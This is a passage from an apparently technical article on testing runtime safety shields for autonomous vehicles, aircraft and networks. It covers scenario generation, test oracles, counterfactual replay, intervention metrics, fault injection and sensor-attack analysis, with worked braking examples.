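When Cui and colleagues limited the hostile car to its ten most likely moves, the collision rate dropped to 20.3%. A generator restricted too tightly to realistic behavior may hardly test the system at all.

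*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for scenarios that are physically survivable but in which the driving system still fails. It calculates a physical feasibility score from the vehicles' minimum braking distances, and allows for a sideways escape. A learned predictor estimates how close the tested car is to crashing. While the feasibility score stays above a threshold, the generator makes the traffic more dangerous. When the score is below the threshold or about to fall below it, the generator prioritizes restoring a way out.

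Their main objection to an earlier generator, FREA, is that its feasible region depends on the driving program. A better program may survive a state from which that one cannot recover, and leaving such states out hides failures that engineers could fix. Cui and colleagues see the same problem, so they use FREA's training method but collect data from more than one driving program, hoping to learn a wider region.

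ScenePilot's scenarios caused collisions in 89.3% of runs across eight types of traffic situation, compared with 83.1% for the best competing generator. However, the tested controllers were simple and received only four numbers, one of which indicated whether there was a vehicle ahead. A driving program that used raw sensor data crashed in only 16% of ScenePilot's scenarios for left turns across oncoming traffic. The failures were also useful for training. After Ruan and colleagues retrained a controller on the generated scenarios, its collision rate on separate routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%.

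Neither generator targets shields, and a shield tester would have to move the boundary of the search. ScenePilot's braking distances assume an instant reaction, which lets the braking vehicle avoid a crash from 10 metres away at 10 m/s. In the test matrix, which includes the delay, it crashes even from 11 metres. To test the trigger, the search should therefore include only states from which the specified fallback can still succeed after the specified delay. Crashes from states between that boundary and the physical limit are worth collecting separately, because a faster computer, or a fallback that can steer as well as brake, might prevent them.

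## Judging whether each intervention was right

An automated search can produce thousands of runs overnight, and each one needs a verdict from a rule or computation called a test oracle. The simplest oracle passes every run that ends without a crash.

### Why "no crash" is too weak a test

A shield that always keeps the brakes on never lets the vehicle hit the wall, so it would pass every run. A broken shield can also pass by luck. If the monitor has stopped working and the controller happens to brake by itself 14 metres from the wall, the vehicle stops safely and the run looks like a success.

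A learned controller without a shield can complete many random trials without a collision and still be unsafe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 controllers for a simple simulated navigation task and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs that would make each of them behave unsafely. Some of those inputs may never occur in practice. However, the five did collide in another evaluation, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those are rates per run, a controller with the median rate of 0.33% would complete 100 runs without a collision about 72% of the time.

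### Six checks on a recorded run

A better oracle needs a fuller recording that contains the true state, the state according to the shield's sensors, the proposed command, the monitor's decision, the command sent to the actuators and the machine's response, all timed by the same clock.

1. **Was the state still recoverable when the shield could first have detected the danger?** If not, the only question left is whether the shield reduced the harm as specified.
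2. **Did the trigger condition hold?** It helps to calculate the condition twice in each cycle, once from the true state and once from the shield's own readings. If only the true state meets it, the fault lies in the sensors.
3. **Did the monitor report it?** If the shield's readings met the condition and the monitor reported nothing, the code doesn't match the specification. The same is true if the monitor reported a danger when the condition did not hold.
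4. **Did the command change in time?** The monitor may detect the danger promptly and the new command may still reach the brakes late.
5. **Did the fallback keep the system safe?** It must have brought the system to its specified safe state without breaking any safety limit on the way.
6. **Did the shield return control correctly?** The answer depends on the design. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, list three acceptable endings for an automatic escape from terrain. The autopilot can keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, it can hand the aircraft straight back, or it can return to whatever state it was in before the escape.

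In a run without danger, the correct result is that the trigger condition never holds and the shield does nothing.

Suppose the braking vehicle is 12.86 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, a few millimetres outside its trigger distance, and its controller is accelerating at 2 m/s². The shield should let this command through, override the controller at the next check 0.1 s later, and have the brakes working after 0.2 s. In the recording, they start working after 0.3 s. By then the vehicle is travelling at 10.6 m/s and needs 11.24 metres to stop, but the wall is only 9.77 metres away. The vehicle is 1.47 metres short of its stopping distance, so it hits the wall at √(2 × 5 × 1.47), or about 3.8 m/s.

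The recording also shows that the monitor reported the danger on time but the braking command left the computer one cycle late. The run therefore passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. An engineer who knew only about the crash might have added 1.47 metres to the trigger distance. That would have prevented this crash but left the software fault in place and made the shield brake earlier in every other run.

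### Replaying a run without the shield

The six checks establish whether the shield followed its specification, but not whether the intervention did any good. In a simulator, the tester can find that out by counterfactual replay:

1. Restore the simulation to the moment just before the override.
2. Switch the shield off and let the controller's own commands through.
3. Continue until the system reaches a safe state or breaks a safety limit.

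If the replay ends safely, the intervention was unnecessary. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) use the same criterion in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, where they call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation of the safety specification.

A needless intervention can still be correct. Suppose the vehicle is 12.76 metres from the wall at a steady 10 m/s, just inside the trigger distance, and the shield brakes. In the replay, the controller holds its speed for one more cycle, then brakes fully and stops 0.76 metres short of the wall. The override was needless, but the specification required it because the shield could not predict the controller's next command. Testers should record separately whether each intervention was correct and whether it was needed. If many are correct but needless, the engineers need to change the specification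 rather than debug the code.

Replay can also make a poor intervention look good. Suppose the shield brakes 30 metres from a wall, and the controller would have continued at 10 m/s and hit it. The replay without the shield ends in a crash, so the intervention counts as necessary, although the shield could have waited another 1.9 seconds. To detect this, the tester has to vary when the shield intervenes.

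### The last workable moment

The tester restores the simulation again, lets the controller continue, and starts the fallback one cycle later in each replay. The last start that still keeps the system safe is the last workable moment. For the vehicle that starts 12.86 metres from the wall and accelerates, the replays give these results:

| Brakes take effect after | Distance left | Distance needed | Result |
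| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | 12.86 m | 10.00 m | Stops 2.86 m short of the wall |
| 0.1 s | 11.85 m | 10.40 m | Stops 1.45 m short of the wall |
| 0.2 s | 10.82 m | 10.82 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 0.3 s | 9.77 m | 11.24 m | Hits the wall at 3.8 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 8.70 m | 11.66 m | Hits the wall at 5.4 m/s |

The brakes must take effect within 0.2 s and need 0.1 s to respond, so the override can come no later than the check at 0.1 s. The specification requires the override at that same check, which is evidence that the trigger formula and the simulator match.

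The result depends on what the controller does before the fallback brakes. If the controller had held 10 m/s instead of accelerating, braking could have started 0.29 s later. A trigger that allows for the worst command the controller could give will therefore seem slightly early in most replays, which is not a fault.

Braking works less well the later it starts, so a tester could save time by repeatedly halving the interval between a start that works and one that doesn't. Other fallbacks may fail at one moment and work later. Swerving, for example, may fail while a cyclist is alongside and work a second later, when the cyclist has passed. For such a fallback, the tester has to try starting at every cycle, and should report any failures between successes as well as the last success.

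### What replay requires of the simulator

Besides the vehicle's position and speed, the simulator must restore the controller's memory, the shield's timers and latches, sensor readings and commands still in transit, and the state of every other road user. Replaying the run with the shield still on is a simple way to test the saved state. If the result differs from the recording, something is missing from that state, and a replay without the shield can't be trusted either.

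The other road users must also be able to react. If the simulator plays back their recorded movements, a car that braked for the shielded vehicle will brake at the same moment in the replay, even if that vehicle is now somewhere else. The replay may then show a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

Random events cause a similar problem. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If the vehicle takes one more sensor reading in the replay than in the recording, every later number shifts by one place, and a pedestrian who stayed on the kerb may now step out. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence keeps the gusts, sensor errors and pedestrians the same in both versions.

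But a single matched replay shows only what would have happened under one set of random events. Suppose the shield brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb who would have stepped out 5% of the time. In 19 cases out of 20, the intervention will look needless in the matched replay. A fairer method is to restore the moment of the override and run 200 replays with fresh random events. If 10 of them end in a collision, the estimated risk is 5%, which the tester can compare with the limit in the specification. If that limit is 1%, the shield was right to brake. An estimate close to the limit needs more replays and a confidence interval.

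The last workable moment then depends on the required reliability. If the vehicle's brakes respond one cycle late in 10% of runs, an override at 0.1 s prevents the crash in 90% of replays, while an override at 0 s prevents it in all of them. A tester who requires 99% reliability would put the last workable moment at 0 s, one cycle earlier than one who accepts 90%.

### Rates, margins and costs

Verdicts on single runs are useful for finding faults. To compare shields, testers need measures that cover many runs.

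The missed intervention rate is the share of dangerous episodes in which the shield fails to act in time. The needless intervention rate has several possible denominators, which can give very different impressions. Suppose a controller makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them dangerous. The shield catches 99 of those and also overrides 0.1% of the safe decisions, or about 100, so about half of its interventions are needless. If engineers then improve the controller so that only 10 decisions are dangerous, that share rises to about 91%, although the shield has not changed. Needless interventions per hour of operation better reflect what users will experience, and the rate per safe decision is better for comparing shields.

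The reaction margin is the time from the intervention to the last workable moment, so a late intervention has a negative margin. The margin is −0.1 s in the run that ends at 3.8 m/s and 1.9 s for the vehicle that brakes at 30 metres. A large margin is not always a fault. LeClair and colleagues use a related measure, the time a pilot still has to react. They judge from limited flight tests that a light aircraft may reasonably intervene when an unaware, disoriented pilot has 4 to 10 seconds left. The F-16's developers allowed only 1.5 seconds. Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, and their aircraft can pull up much harder than light aircraft.

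The size of the correction is the difference between the proposed command and the command that the shield sends. If the controller proposes 2 m/s² of acceleration and the shield brakes at 5 m/s², the correction is 7 m/s². This measure is fairer to filtering shields than a count of interventions. A filter that adjusts the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² in 40 cycles has intervened 40 times, while a switching shield that applies full braking for 3 cycles has intervened 3 times. Added up over time, their corrections are almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.1 m/s.

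A shield takes computing time even when it doesn't change the controller's action. In Corsi and colleagues' navigation task, adding a shield multiplied computing time by 31 to 40, although it overrode only about 5% to 11% of actions. To reduce this overhead, they prove in advance where the controller is safe and run the shield only elsewhere. Testers should report the slowest cycle as well as the average, because one missed deadline can cause a crash.

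Lost task performance is how much worse the machine does its ordinary work with the shield on, such as how much longer it takes to deliver a parcel. The comparison should use only scenarios that the controller survives both with and without the shield. Otherwise a crash that ends a run early may look like a quick delivery.

### How Shi and colleagues measured AEGIS

Shi and colleagues' method, AEGIS, builds simple shields automatically. Each shield has a fallback, a linear formula that calculates a command from the state. The shield compares this command with the learned controller's and switches to the fallback if the two differ by more than a threshold. Because the shield responds to disagreement instead of measuring danger directly, it can override a command that is unusual but safe.

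The team tested its shields on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a self-driving car and a pole balanced on a cart, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 control steps for each system. It measured effectiveness by the number of runs that broke a safety limit, efficiency by the time and memory the shield added, and permissiveness by the number of interventions and the share of them that were necessary. The table gives the averages for these shields and for VRL, an earlier method with a more complicated trigger.

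| Setup | Violations per 1,000 runs | Interventions | Added time | Added memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 79 | none | none | none |
| VRL | 0 | 473 | 2.76 s | 3.34 MB |
| AEGIS | 0 | 313 | 1.28 s | 0.85 MB |
| AEGIS with a random threshold | 117 | 642 | 3.99 s | 0.85 MB |

(The paper's summary gives 384 interventions for AEGIS, but the results for the eight systems average 313.)

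Violation counts alone could not have distinguished AEGIS from VRL, but AEGIS intervened a third less often, and the share of its interventions that were necessary was 10.2% higher. The evidence that the shields are effective is stronger for some systems than for others. Without a shield, the quadcopter's controller broke a limit in 182 of 1,000 runs, so its shield had many violations to prevent. The controller for a platoon of four cars did so in only 7, which makes that shield's perfect record much less informative.

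Shi and colleagues found that the number of necessary interventions doesn't always match the number of violations that occur without a shield. An override puts the system on a new path, which may avoid the original danger but lead to another. A tester therefore needs a separate replay for each intervention, not one for the whole run.

The shields also made the systems slower to settle. The learned controllers alone took 13.3 steps on average to reach a steady state, and with AEGIS they took 23.6. The fallback alone took 25.1, so the shields removed most of the learned controllers' speed advantage. A tester who looked only at the modest number of interventions would have badly underestimated this slowdown.

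### Needless activations in light aircraft

Tests with simulated controllers can't show how often a shield would disturb ordinary users. Hook, Urban and colleagues used recordings of real flights instead in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle* (2025), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. They tested an automatic ground collision avoidance system that NASA had designed and tuned for a small aeroplane. The system continually predicts the aeroplane's path for a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It activates when the last remaining safe path is about to come within 50 feet of the terrain.

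The recordings came from Cessna 172s flying near Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles County between January and April 2021. Aircraft broadcast their position and velocity about once a second, and the team collected 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours. The broadcasts don't include the bank angle, so the team estimated it from the flight path, without allowing for wind. The team then ran the monitor along each recorded path and noted when the monitor would have activated. Because the monitor never controlled an aircraft, the recordings show what happened without the shield, which counterfactual replay has to reconstruct.

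The system would have activated at least once in 34.05% of the segments. It would have activated 6,757 times in all, or about twice per flight hour. Most activations occurred near runways, often when pilots were practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again. The system was supposed to stay inactive inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, these rectangles cut the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34%. Most of the remaining activations happened just outside them.

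Hook and colleagues called the activations "unrequired" because none of the flights ended in a collision. This applies the no-crash oracle to the pilot and has the same weakness. If a pilot cleared a ridge by 10 feet through luck, the activation would count against the system. The team examined individual flights and found that some activations were warranted, including several on a training flight in which the pilot practised emergency landings. In fewer than 1% of cases, the recorded altitude had wrongly dropped almost to zero. These corrections would lower the 34% figure, but probably not by much, since the vast majority of the activations came near airports.

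The share of flights is a more reliable result than the number of activations. A real activation would have changed the flight path, so later activations in the same recording might not have happened. About 4% of the segments contained five or more activations, mostly from pilots flying repeated circuits of an airport.

LeClair and colleagues report few needless activations in 53 test flights with another version of the system. Those flights lasted 61.3 hours, so a rate of two per hour would have produced about 120 activations. The versions, the flying or the ways of counting must have differed considerably.

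Hook and colleagues also simulated 64,493 flights over southern California, many of them heading for the ground, to measure how well the system prevents crashes. The system activated in 49,804 flights, and 771 of those still ended in a crash, which gives a protection rate of 98.45%. But this rate counts every activation without a crash as a success, even if the aircraft would have cleared the terrain anyway. A system that activated in every flight at a safe height would score close to 100%. Replaying the flights without the system would show how many crashes it prevented.

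Replay would also help explain the 771 crashes. LeClair and colleagues distinguish an unresolved collision, which the system tries but fails to prevent, from an induced collision, which it causes. In both cases the recording shows an activation followed by a crash, so only a replay without the activation can show which kind occurred.

In one further simulation, the aircraft crashed without an activation. The team discarded it because the aircraft had started very close to the terrain, and reported a miss rate of 0.00%. The exclusion may well be justified, but testers should set the exclusion rule before the runs and apply it to every crash. Some of the 771 may also have started too close to the ground to escape.

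### Trading missed interventions against needless ones

Moving a trigger usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the brakes sometimes respond one cycle late, the braking vehicle's trigger at 12.86 metres will allow some crashes. Moving it to 14.33 metres gives the brakes the extra 0.1 s and prevents those crashes. But if a controller is already braking gently from 14 metres and would stop 1.5 metres short of the wall, the new trigger overrides it immediately, although the original would not have intervened.

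A fair comparison runs the same scenarios with several trigger settings and reports both error rates for each. With a random threshold, for example, AEGIS intervened twice as often as with the chosen one and allowed more violations than having no shield at all, perhaps because it switched controllers at the wrong moments. Better sensors or more accurate predictions can also reduce both error rates. In the NASA system, the predicted escape paths lay below the aircraft's true paths, and the stored terrain was typically about 15 feet too high. These errors are on the safe side, but they make the system activate earlier than necessary.

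Shi and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising

log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1),

where V is the number of violations, N the number of necessary interventions and I the number of all interventions. The formula looks as if it puts safety first, but it can prefer a crash. With no violations and 10 necessary interventions out of 99, the score is −0.10. With one violation and 90 necessary interventions out of 99, it is −0.21, which is better. Their chosen thresholds produced no violations in the tests, so this did no harm there. For a machine that can injure people, it is safer to set a maximum for missed interventions first and then minimise needless ones among the settings that meet it.

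The maximum acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each error does. LeClair and colleagues propose different limits for light aircraft, based partly on those for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. Activations that could induce a collision should occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours en route, or once in 10,000 near airports. For activations that are merely needless, the goal is one in 1,000 hours in cruise over mountains, and up to one in 10 hours is acceptable in continuous low flight there. They also accept that the system will sometimes fail to save an aircraft, because the aircraft would probably have crashed without it.

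Testers summarise the system's effect on safety with a risk ratio, which is the risk of a collision when the system is in use divided by the risk without it. If 10 aircraft would have crashed without the system, and with it one of them still crashes and the system causes one new crash, the ratio is 0.2. Needless activations that cause no collision don't affect the ratio, so testers have to report them separately.

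Even a necessary intervention can have a drawback. Rife, Huang and Guyer (2019), in *Applying Sensor Integrity Concepts to Detect Intermittent Bugs in Aviation Software*, studied a monitor that switches from a complex autopilot to a very simple one that can only land the aircraft safely. A missed fault endangers the aircraft, but any alarm, true or false, ends the mission. They therefore set separate limits for the risk of system failure and the risk of interruption, and count every alarm towards the interruption limit.

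Needless interventions can eventually lead to missed ones. Ground proximity warnings in aircraft have long had this problem. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive false warnings as the main limitation of the systems of their day, because pilots soon learned to ignore them. According to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*, British data from 2005 and 2006 contained seven times as many false and needless terrain warnings as genuine ones. Pilots can't ignore an automatic shield, but they can switch it off, so a tester who assumes it is always on will overestimate how much protection a very cautious trigger provides.

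## Testing with a wrong model, faulty sensors and delays

The braking vehicle's trigger distance of 12.86 metres is correct only if the brakes, the sensor and the computer perform as the designer assumed. A tester has to break these assumptions deliberately, a method called fault injection, to find out how far the real vehicle can differ from them before the shield fails.

### Turning assumptions into faults

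Most shields depend on six kinds of assumption. For each one, the tester chooses a fault and makes it worse in steps until the shield fails.

| Assumption | Fault to inject | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics: the brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Weaker brakes | 4.8, 4.6, 4.4 m/s² and so on |
| Disturbances: the road is level | A downhill slope | 1% at a time, which costs about 0.1 m/s² of braking |
| Sensor error: the distance is exact | Readings that are too long, or frozen | 0.5 m or one cycle at a time |
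| Delay: the brakes take effect within 0.2 s | A late response | One cycle at a time |
| Behaviour of others: the obstacle stands still | An approaching obstacle | 0.5 m/s at a time |
| Computing deadline: every check finishes within its cycle | Extra work for the processor | Until one check in 1,000 overruns, then one in 100 |

The fault has to change the simulated vehicle but not the shield's model of it. If the simulator and the shield read the brake strength from the same settings file and the tester changes it there, the shield's trigger adjusts to match, and the test passes even though the shield's model was never wrong.

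Faults that produce plausible readings are often worse than obvious ones. A monitor can detect a missing reading and brake, but a reading frozen at 13.5 metres looks valid. When a check overruns its deadline, the monitor has no result, and the test should record what the vehicle does in the meantime. Repeating the last approved command is dangerous. Braking is safer, though a busy processor could then cause needless stops.

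### Weak brakes and the margin that covers them

Suppose the brakes really deliver 4 m/s² and the shield triggers at 12.86 metres as specified. When the brakes take effect, the vehicle is travelling at 10.4 m/s with 10.82 metres left, but it needs 10.4²/(2 × 4) = 13.52 metres to stop. That is 2.70 metres more than it has, so it hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

Putting 4 m/s² into the trigger formula gives a trigger distance of 15.56 metres, which covers the shortfall exactly. The extra distance depends on speed, rising from 0.73 metres at 5 m/s to 2.70 metres at 10 m/s and 5.93 metres at 15 m/s. Adding 2.70 metres at every speed would therefore make the shield brake too early below 10 m/s and too late above it. With a sensor range of 25 metres, the new assumption also lowers the top speed from about 14.4 m/s to 12.9 m/s.

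The other drawback is needless interventions. In the controlled stops from the test matrix, a vehicle with working brakes slows at a steady 4 m/s² and would stop 2 metres from the wall without intervention. The table shows how many of these stops each trigger would interrupt.

| Braking the shield assumes | Trigger distance at 10 m/s | Result if the brakes deliver 4 m/s² | Controlled stops interrupted |
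| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 m/s² | 12.86 m | Hits the wall at 4.7 m/s | None |
| 4.5 m/s² | 14.06 m | Hits the wall at 3.5 m/s | None |
| 4.0 m/s² | 15.56 m | Stops just at the wall | From 10 and 15 m/s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 17.49 m | Stops 1.93 m short of the wall | From 5, 10 and 15 m/s |

Assuming the brakes are 0.5 m/s² weaker causes no extra overrides in these tests, but assuming they are another 0.5 m/s² weaker makes the shield override two out of three stops. With the trigger at 15.56 metres, the controller can avoid overrides only by braking at about 3.6 m/s² or less, compared with about 4.5 m/s² under the original trigger. Whether the larger margin is worthwhile depends on how often the brakes are really that weak, and a brake test before each trip might be less of a burden than a permanent margin.

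### Finding the failure boundary

A single test with the brakes at 4 m/s² gives a pass or a fail that depends mostly on the tester's choice of 4, and it does not show how close that value is to the limit at which the shield starts to fail. It is more useful to weaken the brakes until the vehicle hits the wall and report the deceleration at which that happens. If the limit lies between 3 and 5 m/s², repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a fail, as in the search for the last workable moment, locates it to within 0.05 m/s² in six runs.

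Tests need to search the whole range of sensor errors, because a larger error is not always more dangerous. If the monitor rejects implausible readings, an error of 20 metres may cause a safe stop, while an error of 2 metres may go unnoticed and cause a crash.

Faults also combine. The next table gives the weakest braking, in m/s², that still stops the vehicle in time from 10 m/s when the shield uses the more cautious trigger, at 15.56 metres. "Crash" means that the vehicle hits the wall even with fully working brakes.

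| Distance reads too long by | Brakes on time | 0.1 s late | 0.2 s late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 4.00 | 4.51 | Crash |
| 1 m | 4.32 | 4.90 | Crash |
| 2 m | 4.70 | Crash | Crash |

These values form a failure boundary between the combinations of faults the shield can handle and those it can't. Testing one fault at a time would miss much of this boundary. The shield prevents a collision when braking deceleration is 4.2 m/s² or when the response is 0.1 s late, but with both faults together the vehicle hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

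The boundary means little until someone measures how bad conditions get in practice. If the weakest braking on a wet road is 4.6 m/s², the shield has less than 0.1 m/s² in reserve when the brakes also respond one cycle late. Comparing the boundary between software versions also shows whether an update has reduced the reserve. An update that raises the minimum braking the shield needs from 4.0 to 4.3 m/s² would still pass a fixed test at 4.5 m/s².

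### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

An error in a shared sensor can make both the learned controller and the monitor fail. Suppose the braking vehicle uses the original trigger and has one distance sensor, which reads 3 metres too long. The controller plans an ordinary stop at 4 m/s², ending 2 metres from the wall. Because of the error, it starts braking 3 metres late and hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The monitor uses the same readings, so it calculates a margin of at least 1.16 metres throughout and never intervenes. The log records a distance of 3 metres to the wall at impact.

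With a separate, accurate sensor, the monitor would have triggered at a true distance of 12.86 metres, before the controller began to brake at 11.5 metres.

A second sensor helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the first sensor's. If each sensor misleads in one approach out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both mislead together in one approach out of a million. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as low sun, that cause alone makes both mislead in one approach out of 100,000.

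The tester should therefore list everything that both the monitor and the controller depend on, including power supplies, clocks, maps and the software that cleans up sensor data, and inject a fault into each. Injecting the same fault into the controller's input alone, the monitor's input alone and then both shows whether the separation works. These tests need the real learned controller, or a script that reads the faulty value and responds to it, because a script that accelerates regardless of its inputs can't reproduce the joint error.

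### Synergistic Simplex

A shield that is completely separate from the learned part of the system can't use that part's information, which would often make the shield less cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a shield may use such information. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program searches laser scans for obstacles that the learned system has missed. Geometry guarantees that the program detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance. But it can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, and its only response is a full stop, so it may stop a car for an obstacle in the next lane.

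Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the shield and the learned system. The shield can use the lane boundaries estimated by the learned system, and then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes. The shield also reports the violated constraint to the learned planner, which can propose a new action before the shield overrides it.

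Bansal and colleagues decide which learned outputs the shield may use by drawing the software as a graph in which each arrow carries information and, with some probability, faults. The shield may use a function if no path of arrows connects that function with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. They exclude functions upstream of the detector, such as a program that prepares the sensor data, because a fault there could blind both the detector and the shield. If the detector's fault reaches the planner with probability f₁ and the upstream fault reaches the shield with probability f₃, the chance of a failure when both functions are faulty rises from zero to f₁f₃. They also exclude functions downstream of the detector because those would create a loop that their analysis can't handle.

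Lane detection passes this test, but the rule covers only paths between the two functions, not sources they share. Lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and laser data, so one dirty lens could still affect both. To deal with this, the analysis assumes that lane detection is correct, on the grounds that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

Bansal and colleagues write that a lane fault introduces no new failure modes in Synergistic Simplex compared with the older design, Perception Simplex, but their formulas show an added risk. Suppose a lane fault reaches the planner with probability 0.1, an obstacle fault reaches it with probability 0.8, and a lane fault misleads the shield with probability 0.5. If both faults occur, the chance of failure is 10% with Perception Simplex, 46% with Synergistic Simplex and 82% with no shield. The 36-percentage-point difference between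 the two shields comes from cases in which Perception Simplex would have braked but Synergistic Simplex places the obstacle in the wrong lane.

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To make the learned driver miss an obstacle, the team recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present, so every design faced the same error. Each design drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in a neighbouring lane.

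| Design | Crashes, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The replanning link removed needless stops. The team tested it separately in another simulator, nuPlan, because the learned driver in CARLA couldn't accept constraints. In nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, succeeding when the planner began changing lanes early enough.

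None of these runs included a faulty lane estimate, a faulty sensor or a moving obstacle, so they did not test the risk that the new link adds. A tester could shift the estimated lane boundary sideways, 10 centimetres at a time, while the learned driver misses an obstacle ahead. If the obstacle reaches 60 centimetres into the lane, a shift slightly larger than that will place the obstacle in the next lane, and the shield will release the throttle when it should brake.

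### When corrupted readings leave the trigger undecidable

Suppose a vehicle has two distance sensors, one reading 12 metres and the other 20, and the monitor cannot tell which is wrong. The monitor then cannot determine whether its trigger condition holds, however much it computes. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) analyses when a monitor can evaluate its trigger at all. The paper considers a mobile phone network in which a learned program balances load between cells and a monitor hands control to a fallback before a cell overloads. Many of the readings come from phones, and an attacker may own some of those phones.

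The analysis gives three conditions. The first applies when the readings contain no noise and the attacker controls up to q channels (streams of readings). A monitor that does not intervene until the state has actually passed the trigger can then guarantee safety only if the state can still be calculated after any 2q channels are removed. The condition requires 2q rather than q because two different states could fit the same readings, each assuming that a different set of q channels is corrupted, and the remaining channels must be enough to tell the states apart. With three distance sensors, the vehicle can tolerate one bad sensor because the other two agree, but if two bad sensors agree, the good one will look faulty.

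The second condition is weaker because the monitor needs only the part of the state that determines safety. In Al-Eryani's example of six cells in a ring with eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to determine the load in every cell, two if the safety limit applied to a single cell, and three if it applied only to the total load.

Real readings are noisy, which leads to the third condition:

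γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

Here v is the largest total noise over the period the monitor examines, τ is the level at which the monitor triggers, and τ₀ is the level up to which the controller should be free to run. The margin γ measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant part of the state shows up in the readings after the worst 2q channels are removed. In the example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the condition holds for noise up to about 0.046.

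If this condition fails, the monitor can still protect the system by considering every state that fits the readings and triggering if any of them is past the limit, but it may intervene needlessly. The vehicle with readings of 12 and 20 metres would brake, so an attacker who can fake a reading of 12 metres can stop it on an open road. The guarantee still requires a correct model and no more than q corrupted channels.

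Al-Eryani simulated an attack in which a safe and an unsafe state produced identical readings. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never triggered, and the load deviation reached 52.9, against a safety limit of 1. A monitor that considered every explanation triggered at step 13 and kept the peak deviation to 0.58. However, its state estimates described the start of the observation period. When it used them without projecting them forward to the present, it triggered at step 18, two steps after the system had become unsafe. Testers can easily miss this kind of delay because every component runs on time.

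A tester can check the first two conditions by computation alone, by removing each set of 2q channels from the model in turn. However, a small model error can change a yes-or-no result. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to recorded data, an error of about 0.14% changed the tolerable number of corrupted channels from one, the true number, to three. The margin changed only from 0.0757 to 0.0766, so testers should calculate the margin and compare it with noise measured on the real machine.

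Tests can also show the fallback's limits. In one run the attacker used real devices to create extra load instead of sending false readings. The shield kept the network safe at 2 extra sessions per period. At 5 it failed because the fallback couldn't shed load fast enough, even though the monitor triggered correctly. No test can establish how many channels a future attacker will control. The proofs also assume that the same channels stay corrupted throughout. The figures come from small linear models, so they don't carry over to other systems.

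A filtering shield can use the same idea by choosing a command that satisfies its constraint for every plausible state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, simulated a system with 11 sensors, 5 of them corrupted. The system left its safe region without a shield but stayed inside with every filter they tested. Accounting for every possible set of five bad sensors means checking 462 combinations, so they also developed a faster method that combines the worst values of separate parts of the state, even when those values can't occur together. This method also kept the system safe, but it changed the commands more. They left measurement noise to later work.

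Their analysis implies that fault injection should include the dangerous case in which a group of sensors all report the same false but physically possible motion. Random errors are an easy test because corrupted sensors that contradict one another are outvoted. For the vehicle with three distance sensors, a tester should make each pair in turn report the wall as 5 metres farther away than it is, but approaching at the correct speed.

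### Shields that update their model

A shield designed for the weakest possible brakes will stop a vehicle with good brakes too early. An adaptive shield starts from that worst case and relaxes it as measurements come in. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that must stop before a given point, even though its exact response to commands is unknown. The designer proves the shield safe for any values of the unknown parameters within stated bounds, and the shield narrows those bounds during the journey using noisy measurements of acceleration.

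Each update has a small chance of producing a false bound, which the shield deducts from a safety budget, a total probability of failure fixed in advance. Suppose the braking vehicle makes 25 independent measurements that average 5.0 m/s², each with a standard error of 0.5. To keep the chance of a false bound to one in a million, the shield subtracts 4.75 × 0.5/√25, or about 0.48, and assumes braking of at least 4.52 m/s². A shield that initially assumed 3.5 m/s² could then shorten its trigger distance at 10 m/s from 17.49 to about 14 metres.

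Feng and colleagues trained learned controllers in five simulated settings. Without a shield, the controllers crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training; with one, they never crashed. On one set of train tracks, they scored 10.0 without a shield, 9.1 with an adaptive shield and 5.8 with a fixed one, with higher scores for faster journeys. Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time. But the simulations satisfied the shield's assumptions, so the lack of crashes is stronger evidence for the code and proofs than for the assumptions.

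Adaptation brings several new faults to inject:

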